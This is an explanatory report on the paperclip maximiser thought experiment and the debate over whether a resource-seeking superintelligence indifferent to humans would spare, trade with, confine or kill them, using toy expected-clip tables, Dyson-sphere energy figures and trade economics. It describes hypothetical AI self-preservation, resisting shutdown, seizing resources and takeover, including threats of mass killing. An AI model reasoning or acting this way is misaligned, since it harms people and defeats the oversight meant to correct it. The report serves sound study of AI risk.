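# Would a paperclip maximiser spare humans or trade with them? The dispute over resource-seeking AI

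## The paperclip maximiser and its reasons for acting

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Writers on the risks of AI have used it since 2003 as their standard example of a machine that could destroy humanity without malice. The agent neither likes nor dislikes people, and it gives their welfare no weight in its choices. Most versions also make it a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. The usual story ends with the agent killing everyone and turning the Earth into paperclips and the machinery for making them.

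### Origin and purpose of the example

The earliest known public mention of the idea is an email that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a conference paper that described the idea more fully. He presumably wrote the paper some months before the conference, so the dates are not enough to show who had the idea first. Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

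Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and it would still resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine converts the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* returns to the scenario, with an AI that goes on to convert "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe", as quoted in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, the book treats this as a case of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal redirects most resources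 to infrastructure at human expense.

The paperclip maximiser was meant as an example, not a forecast that somebody would build one. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon explain in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* that paperclips suited the example because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they carry little emotional load. Bostrom stated the general claim behind the example in a 2014 interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *It’s Just That It Would Have Some Goal That Is Indifferent To Humans*. He said that almost any goal, if an AI realised it to the maximum, would leave a world with no human beings.

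Yudkowsky has since complained that many people misread the story as being about an AI whose makers asked for paperclips and got what they asked for. He says he had in mind an AI whose makers aimed at something else entirely, but whose internal processes settled on a goal that looks random from outside, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. This is why the newer name is "squiggle maximiser". The finished agent would do the same thing in both versions, but they differ in how an AI might become misaligned, that is, come to have goals its builders did not intend and would not want.

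### How the agent chooses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. The paperclip maximiser's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it wants wire, electricity and its own continued existence only as means to that goal.

Theorists specify how a paperclip maximiser chooses by giving it a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will cause, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

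In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the agent's utility as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand clips that last ten years are therefore worth as much as ten thousand that last one year, so the agent has reason to guard its old clips as well as make new ones. The definition requires only that, of two actions it has evaluated, the agent always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, so it need not calculate perfectly. The examples below count clips and ignore how long they last.

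"Linear" means that every extra clip adds the same amount of utility, whether the agent already has a thousand clips or a trillion. Most human wants are different. A second car, for example, is worth less to most families than the first. Because the agent's utility never levels off, it has no reason to stop turning matter into clips while it can still make more clips than it uses up. Goals with an upper limit raise other complications.

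Linearity also determines how the agent treats risk, because it compares options by their expected number of clips. Suppose that living alongside humans would bring it 950,000 clips for certain, while attacking them would bring a million if the attack succeeded and none if it failed. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the attack would bring an expected 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 clips, so the agent does not attack. With a 96 per cent chance, the expected number is 960,000, so the agent attacks, even though its attitude to humans has not changed.

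The maximiser values a human life in the same way. In a toy world with one agent and one human, the agent expects to make a million clips if nobody interferes. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the human will switch the agent off before it has made any, which lowers the expected total by 1,000 clips. The human can also do useful work that adds 400 clips, so leaving the person alive and free lowers the total by 600 on balance. If the work added 2,000 clips instead, it would raise the total by 1,000 on balance. The person's happiness and wish to live count only if they affect the number of clips.

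### Whether a clever agent could want this

*Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's view that a paperclip maximiser would understand perfectly well what its makers meant, but that doing what they meant would not be its goal. This is his answer to the common reaction that such a machine would be too stupid to be dangerous. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), for example, calls paperclip doom "kind of dumb" and asks whether machines smarter than us would not understand what we had meant.

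That answer rests on the orthogonality thesis. Its standard form, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. One may well call the man irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom allows some weak constraints. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

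In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as impractical theoretical models and as physically possible machines. The paperclip maximiser thought experiment requires only that such an agent be possible.

The best-known philosophical objection to the orthogonality thesis concerns the meaning of "intelligence". According to Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the debate in *Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the thesis might hold for skill at finding means to ends. But Müller and Cannon think an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales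 and colleagues are doubtful, since many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Their reply seems fair, and it is also unclear why seizing factories or designing weapons should take more than skill at finding means to ends.

The orthogonality thesis does not imply that arbitrary goals are likely. Bostrom went further in the same 2012 paper, writing that an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about engineering, which the thesis does not support. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will constrain the goals of actual systems.

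### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

If goals can vary so widely, it might seem that nobody could predict what an unknown AI would do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought otherwise. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which came out in conference proceedings the following year, described a set of "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would:

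- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- make their goals explicit as a utility function, and act more and more like the rational agents of economics;
- protect that utility function, and their measurements of how well they are doing, from tampering;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture Omohundro gave in March 2008, uses the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. The argument begins with self-improvement. A better algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has strong reason to rewrite itself. A careless rewrite could change its goals and ruin every later game, so it also has reason to state those goals clearly and keep them fixed. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. More space, time, matter and energy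 help with almost any goal, including chess.

The argument that a self-improving AI would become economically rational rests on a theorem that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not act as if it maximises expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. A self-improving AI would want to remove such flaws in advance. The argument is weaker than it looks because, as Bostrom points out, an agent with slightly incoherent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them, and the incoherence may save it effort.

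Bostrom's list has five items: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental values raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This is more cautious than Omohundro's claim in the lecture about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". Several philosophers question Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to an agent to what it would pursue.

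Each item has exceptions, and some affect how an agent might deal with humans. Software that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy, so long as something with its goals survives. An agent may also have reason to change its own goals when others can see them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that makes itself value revenge, even to its own detriment, to deter attackers. Bostrom adds the case of an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Self-improvement is also disputed. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs would have good reason to avoid it, because an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original much as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans.

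Resource acquisition matters most for the paperclip story, and Bostrom's argument for it depends on technology. Once an agent can build a self-copying spacecraft, one successful launch gives it access to a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about one small region would then have reason to gather resources from everywhere else, so that it could run more computers and defend that region better. He expects less expansion from agents that can't gather resources easily, or that compete with others of similar power.

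### Two disputes

The example has led to two disputes, which people often confuse. The first is whether an agent that cares only about making paperclips, and gives no weight to human welfare, would still have reason to spare humans or trade with them. The answer depends on whether doing so would lead to more paperclips. The second is whether agents with other goals, particularly the AI systems people actually build, would behave like the paperclip maximiser. Bales and colleagues observe that instrumental convergence could be true and still irrelevant to this second dispute, because what matters is whether resources and survival serve the goals future systems will actually have, and those may not be typical of goals in general.

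Whether a paperclip maximiser would spare humans is a separate question from whether real AIs will resemble one. Someone could think that a true maximiser would kill everyone, but that nobody will ever build anything like it. Someone else could think that many AIs will be as indifferent to people as the maximiser, but would still find humans worth keeping.

### What the agent might do with humans

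Bostrom gives the agent two reasons to act against people. He writes in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that humans might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". If the only problem is that people might switch the agent off, it just needs to prevent them from doing so, and in 2003 Bostrom named persuading people and blocking their interference as alternatives to killing them. But preventing a shutdown would not be enough if the agent wants the atoms in people's bodies, or the land and sunlight that keep them alive.

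In this report, sparing humans means leaving them alive with what they need to go on living, whether or not they give anything back. Trading with them means exchanging goods or services on terms that both sides expect to benefit from. Preserving them means keeping them, or records detailed enough to recreate them, for later use; a person who survives only as a record is dead in the meantime. Disempowerment means the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction means the killing of all humans. Extinction always involves disempowerment, but a disempowered humanity could live on for a very long time, in comfort or in misery.

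In the toy world with one human, suppose that confining the person removes the risk of shutdown and reduces output by 100 clips. Killing the person reduces output by 200 clips but adds 50 from the freed materials. Making a record first reduces output by another 30 and adds an expected 10 from some later use.

| What the agent does | Expected clips |
|---|---|
| Spares the human and leaves them free | 999,000 |
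| Trades for the human's work (400 clips) | 999,400 |
| Confines the human | 999,900 |
| Kills the human | 999,850 |
| Kills the human but preserves a record | 999,830 |

With these made-up figures, the agent takes away the human's freedom but does not kill them. If killing used up only 20 clips, it would give a total of 1,000,030 and be the best choice. If the human's work were worth 2,000 clips, trade would be best, with a total of 1,001,000. An argument that rules out one row of the table may not rule out the others, so showing that the agent would rather not kill people does not show that it would leave them free.

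The choice can also change over time. Bostrom grants that circumstances might make promoting human welfare the best route to an alien goal, but once the agent expected to do better by destroying humanity, its conduct would take "a sinister turn". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that there would be much cooperation. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AIs might well respect one another's property but exclude humans, who would have too little to offer and could do little to resist.

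## What it would cost the agent to leave humans alive

In that toy world, a few made-up numbers determine whether killing humans is better for the agent than sparing them. Several writers have tried to estimate the real numbers. They mostly agree that a superintelligence would lose very little by leaving humans alive, but disagree about how reassuring that is.

### Soares's argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares responds to the hope that an AI with nothing against humans would leave them alone because it would have no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. His answer covers only an AI wholly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life, so it applies directly to the paperclip maximiser.

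Soares first argues that plants and animals store a lot of energy, which an agent could burn to think faster, build faster or launch its spacecraft sooner. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day, though he warns that he has not checked the figure for years.

One objection is that the agent could mine asteroids instead, since the rest of the solar system has far more energy than the Earth. Soares replies that the agent would also want the Sun. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would go dark and freeze, and everyone would die even if the agent never attacked them. The agent can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than the harvesting uses.

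Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival to the first. Taking humans apart sounds easier to him than monitoring them closely enough to stop every such project, especially if they tried to evade it. He therefore thinks the agent would have more than enough reason to kill them.

The biosphere is the weakest part of this case once the agent has left the Earth. If Soares's figure holds on average for the whole planet, living things store about ten days' worth of the Earth's sunlight. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than half a millisecond, so an agent that already had the Sun would gain almost nothing from burning forests. The same store would be very valuable to an agent still confined to the Earth, since it would cover humanity's present energy use for around 400 years.

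### How much sunlight the Earth needs

The Earth catches only a tiny part of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to the Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

The Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts that output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the Earth's share at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

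An agent that wanted to spare the Earth could leave a gap in its Dyson sphere. To lose only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, it would have to move the gap along with the Earth, for instance by having each collector turn edge-on as the planet went by. A simpler design would leave a permanent gap along the Earth's whole orbit. This ring would be as wide as the Earth (2R) and as long as the orbit (2πd), so its area would be 4πRd and its share of the sphere R/d, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is 4d/R, or nearly 100,000, times the share taken by the moving gap, because most of the light passing through the ring would miss the Earth. The agent would still lose less than a hundredth of one per cent of the Sun's output.

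These calculations treat the Sun as a point, but light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole face. Collectors close to the Sun would therefore have to leave a wider gap, and the agent would need more collectors further out to catch the light that passed through the gap but missed the Earth.

A real Dyson sphere would probably waste some light anyway. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) treats a realistic sphere as a swarm of separate collectors and allows that catching all the light may be impossible. If the collectors follow random orbits and often shade one another, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. Enough collectors to cover the sphere exactly once (τ = 1) would catch only 63 per cent. To reduce the waste to the fraction of sunlight that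 normally reaches the Earth, the agent would need more than 21 times as many collectors. Even the light wasted at τ = 1 wouldn't keep humans alive, because it would leak out in every direction and the Earth would freeze on 37 per cent of its normal sunlight.

Keeping people alive would take much less energy than keeping the Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. The 800 gigawatts is a minimum, because it leaves out the energy lost in growing food and the energy needed to keep people warm. But even with a great deal of waste, housing humans in shelters would take much less energy than leaving them their planet.

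### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky compared Earth's share of the Sun's output to the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The comparison appears in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published in 2024 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work. Arnault had about $170 billion, and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that is about $77. Nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss.

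Yudkowsky was answering a claim he had often heard from people who want faster AI development, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replies that the size of the solar system gives an agent no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Suppose the Sun's whole output would make 10²⁰ paperclips over some period. Leaving the gap would then mean 45 billion fewer clips. That is a tiny fraction of 10²⁰, but the maximiser compares totals, so it closes the gap unless leaving it open would bring in at least 45 billion clips some other way.

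The analogy shows little more than that. Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, and Yudkowsky himself says that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The comparison therefore can't settle whether a particular AI would want humans to live, or whether it would get something back for the sunlight. Yudkowsky uses a separate argument, about comparative advantage, to deny that people could earn their sunlight through trade. He also argues that humans couldn't count on random generosity, because Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on.

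The $77 figure is also based on an agent that owns only one star. Ord estimates that a civilisation spread across every galaxy within reach could collect about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that. If sparing humans meant giving up only that sunlight, the loss to an agent with ambitions on that scale would be too small to matter in any practical calculation, though still more than zero.

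### What a delay would cost

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, objected to Soares's essay in a comment underneath it. He wanted numbers, and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought the Dyson sphere was a less important and less plausible cause of death than ordinary industrial pollution, and that the main disadvantage of sparing people would be the time lost in keeping the Earth habitable.

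Heat from industry could by itself make the Earth uninhabitable. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Ord puts humanity's energy use at about 12 trillion watts, which is roughly one part in 15,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If that use doubled fourteen times, industry would give off about as much heat as the Sun supplies, and the Earth would have to radiate at least twice as much as it does now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the average surface temperature would climb from about 15°C to around 70°C, even before any change in the atmosphere. To prevent this, an agent would have to move its factories into space before letting them grow, which would slow it down.

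Christiano guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year". He thought it would be hours or days if an AI's abilities and industry grew extremely fast, a view he associates with MIRI and finds implausible.

A month's delay would shrink the region the agent could ever reach, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and distant galaxies keep passing out of range. Ord calculates that a signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year about three of these are lost, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion. Scaling that yearly rate to shorter and longer delays gives the following losses.

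| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 part in 44 trillion |
| 1 day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

A billionth of all resources therefore corresponds to a delay of five years, and a trillionth to a delay of about two days. Christiano's one-month delay falls between them.

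Ord's rate assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that a different model could change the limits. The proportions hardly depend on the spacecraft's speed, provided it is at least 2 per cent of the speed of light. His figure leaves out the fuel that stars burn while the agent waits. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year of waiting wastes about one part in ten billion of its light. This makes the loss larger but doesn't change its order of magnitude.

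Galaxies are a suitable unit for measuring this agent's resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that goods and services are the wrong measure for a superintelligence, because in the long run only matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would constrain it.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches much the same estimate as Christiano. Redwood thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, while using well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled. Keeping people only as computer emulations of their brains would take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

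Yet Redwood also accepts Soares's conclusion about an indifferent agent. If AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, Redwood expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. Soares told Christiano that his essay was about AIs that do not care at all, and that he had not thought much about how many people a more caring AI would spare. Soares seems to be right about the AIs that do not care. By delaying a month, the maximiser would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, with billions of stars it could have made into paperclips, and it would not give that up without getting something in return.

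On Christiano's numbers, a tiny change in the agent's prospects could change whether it spares humans. Ord remarks that a civilisation should be willing to wait a year if doing so raised its chance of success by one part in five billion. Similarly, the maximiser should accept a month's delay if keeping humans alive improved its prospects by more than one part in 60 billion. But if leaving them alive added even a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent would lose everything, the expected loss would be about 60 times the loss from the delay.

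### Matter, industry and threats

Bostrom gives two motives an agent could have for acting against people, which are their value as raw material and the threat they might pose. A third is that the agent might want to expand without spending resources to protect anyone from side effects such as the heat from industry.

The danger humans pose to the agent matters most at the start, when they could still win. MIRI's *The Problem* compares people to a wall between an AI and its goal, an obstacle that a capable AI would look for a way past. Christiano agrees that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict. It might also threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat.

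He thinks this motive would shrink to almost nothing for a very powerful AI. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggested posting several superintelligent guards for every person, which need not use much energy compared with the people themselves. This is a good reply to Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence. An agent that already runs the world's factories and computers could watch them for unauthorised projects, and anything humans built in secret would start far behind the agent.

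Even once it was secure, the agent would still have the other two motives. It would still want more paperclips, and human bodies would still contain usable matter, though so little that the delay to industry from sparing people would count for far more. The agent wouldn't have to decide to kill anyone, because people would die if it used no resources to keep them alive.

The agent would also lose less by sparing people as time went on. While it is building its first interstellar probes, any delay holds up every later settlement. Once the probes have left, the Earth is one planet among a vast number, and the agent would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. By then, though, the heat from building the probes might already have killed everyone.

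An agent that is safe from humans may still be threatened by other AIs, and Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth. Its rival then has twice as much industry. If they divide everything in that proportion, the AI that paused gets a third of the total instead of half. This loss of a sixth of everything is ten billion times what an agent with no competitors would lose by waiting a month. If both could agree to pause, neither would fall behind. Soares doubts there would be a long fight over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

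An impatient agent could also lose more by sparing humans. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a gain one period later compared with the same gain now. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a month's delay reduces the value of everything the agent hopes for by 1 per cent, and very small reasons to spare humans would no longer be enough. Redwood points out that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

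Yudkowsky defines the paperclip maximiser as perfectly patient, meaning that it values a year of a paperclip's existence the same whenever that year comes. If it also had no rivals and faced no threat from humans, it would spare them only if they were worth more paperclips to it than about a quarter of a galaxy.

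## Whether trade with humans would pay better than taking their land

Work is the obvious thing for people to offer a paperclip maximiser in return for keeping their sunlight. A well-known result in economics seems to imply that the maximiser would always gain by buying some human work, however good its own machines became.

### Ricardo's law

The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

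| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total time alone | Total time with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both get what they wanted in less time.

This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to make the other. In the time Freedonia takes to make a hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns. In the time Sylvania takes to make one, it could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hotdog, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, even though Freedonia makes them faster. Both countries are better off if they trade each hotdog for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns.

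Ricardo's law is about whether countries do better by trading than by being left alone. It assumes that both countries will survive however little they earn, which Yudkowsky disputes, and that neither can take the other's land or workers. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that the law applies only to parties who own themselves and can refuse to trade. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still want the Portuguese to make whatever they were relatively good at, but he would not have to leave them any better off.

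In the hotdog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two hours, a wholly selfish Freedonia would do better to invade, even though Ricardo's arithmetic would still be correct.

### The condition for keeping a person

Let h be the agent's yearly gain from trading with a person, after subtracting what it gives in return. Let m be its yearly gain from using that person's land, food and energy itself. If removing people takes few resources, the agent spares the person only while h is at least m.

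Suppose the agent has factories but few robots. A mechanic keeps its wire-drawing machines running, which adds 50,000 clips a year, and the goods it pays her with would otherwise have made 20,000 clips, so h is 30,000. If m, the number of clips the agent could make each year from her house, fields and electricity, is only 12,000, it makes more clips by keeping her.

Some years later, a robot can do the same repairs for 3,000 clips a year. The agent will now pay the mechanic no more than that, so h can't exceed 3,000 even if she works for almost nothing. Better factories have meanwhile raised m to 40,000. The agent would still rather trade with her than leave her alone, as Ricardo's law implies, but it would gain most by removing her.

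This limit on h holds generally, because a person's work is never worth more to the agent than the resources it would otherwise use to get the work done. The person is therefore worth keeping only if she uses fewer resources, including her pay, than the agent's own machines would use for the same work. She needs an absolute advantage in turning scarce resources into something the agent wants, not just a comparative advantage.

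*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which an AI gains far more by taking a person's resources than by trading. The person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps one video for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it would gain a thousand times the energy it saves by trading, enough to make 500 videos.

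Removing people may also be expensive, an expense the agent has to subtract from m. Some historical evidence suggests that such costs matter. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) modelled the choice white settlers and Native Americans faced between fighting over land and negotiating for it. According to a summary in The American Conservative, they found that the relative costs of fighting and negotiating explained much of what happened. Disputes were more likely to turn violent when fighting became cheaper, for example because one side had better weapons, and more likely to end in a bargain when a tribe's land rights were clear.

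### Ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks they are wrong about the reason. Ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into small cracks. People can't get most of this by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take their crumbs.

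She also estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and assumes that $5 a day would tempt them away from foraging. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore sweep the cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

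Grace concludes that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what the job is or what they would get for it, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If people could offer ants even a simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. An AI could talk to humans, so it wouldn't face this obstacle to trade.

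Grace is right that a huge difference in power does not by itself make trade pointless. But her ants live on things people hardly want, so m is close to zero. If a colony occupies a site where someone wants to build a hospital, the builder compares the colony's services with the value of the site. The ants can move to another field, but an agent that wants the whole planet would have nowhere to send people. Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, and that at some point humans may have no such advantage over AI. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful.

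Soares argues more generally that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, and that humans are probably not the best trading partners their atoms could make. So being more useful than today's robots would not be enough if the agent could build something better out of the same resources.

The argument is less convincing about atoms than about land and energy. A human body contains little matter, and the agent could build its better partner out of a rock instead. It would then have both the person and the new machine, unless the machine needed the sunlight or land that the person was using.

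### Horses and cows

Horses are the usual example of workers replaced by machines. They presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but their numbers still fell sharply because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Soares adds that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them, a reason that would not protect humans from an agent that likes only paperclips.

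In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why humans should do better than horses did. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in, but AIs are much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. People can also use new technology to get more done, whereas horses could not operate tractors. Finally, people own the AIs and will spend much of the resulting wealth on things that other people make.

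The third reason doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which nobody owns and which spends its wealth on paperclips. The other two could still raise h, but they don't guarantee that it stays above m. A worker with excellent tools and a speciality may still use more land and energy than a machine would need for the same work.

The economist Alex Imas distinguishes people from horses in a different way. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a horse was an input that people would happily replace, because they cared only about the result. With some human services, customers are paying partly to have a person provide them. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a one-off art print if a human had made it than if an AI had. But he saw no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't pay extra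 for handmade clips, so it would treat human workers as replaceable inputs, as people treated horses.

Cows have done better than horses, at least in numbers. Soares thinks one big reason people haven't replaced cows is that nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful, and that lab-grown meat could change this. A farmer keeps a cow because her milk and meat are worth more than her pasture, but the farmer decides how she lives and when she dies. Likewise, even if a person's work were worth more than their land, an agent could take most of the land, leave just enough to live on and demand the work as well.

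### Whether human wages could fall below subsistence

Economists have recently studied the similar problem of what would happen to wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work people do. They assume that humans still own property and that AIs do as they are told.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is fairly optimistic about wages. In his model, people or computers can do any job, and the total amount of computing power keeps growing. Computers end up doing all the work that growth depends on, because any part left to humans couldn't grow with the rest and would hold the whole economy back. People can still earn money by doing work that would otherwise use computing power. An accountant, for example, earns what the computing needed to replicate their work could have produced elsewhere. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's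 Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading this as a formal version of the argument for trading with ants.

Restrepo also argues that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as before and earn what they used to. But he admits that this argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own both, so their wages and rents together would still rise.

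Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes the scarcity of land more seriously. He supposes that output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

AIs count as labour, and the amount of land is fixed. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is aY/L. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n, output grows only by a factor of n^(a+b), so the wage is multiplied by n^(−c). With c = 0.1, for example, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages unless technology became twice as productive.

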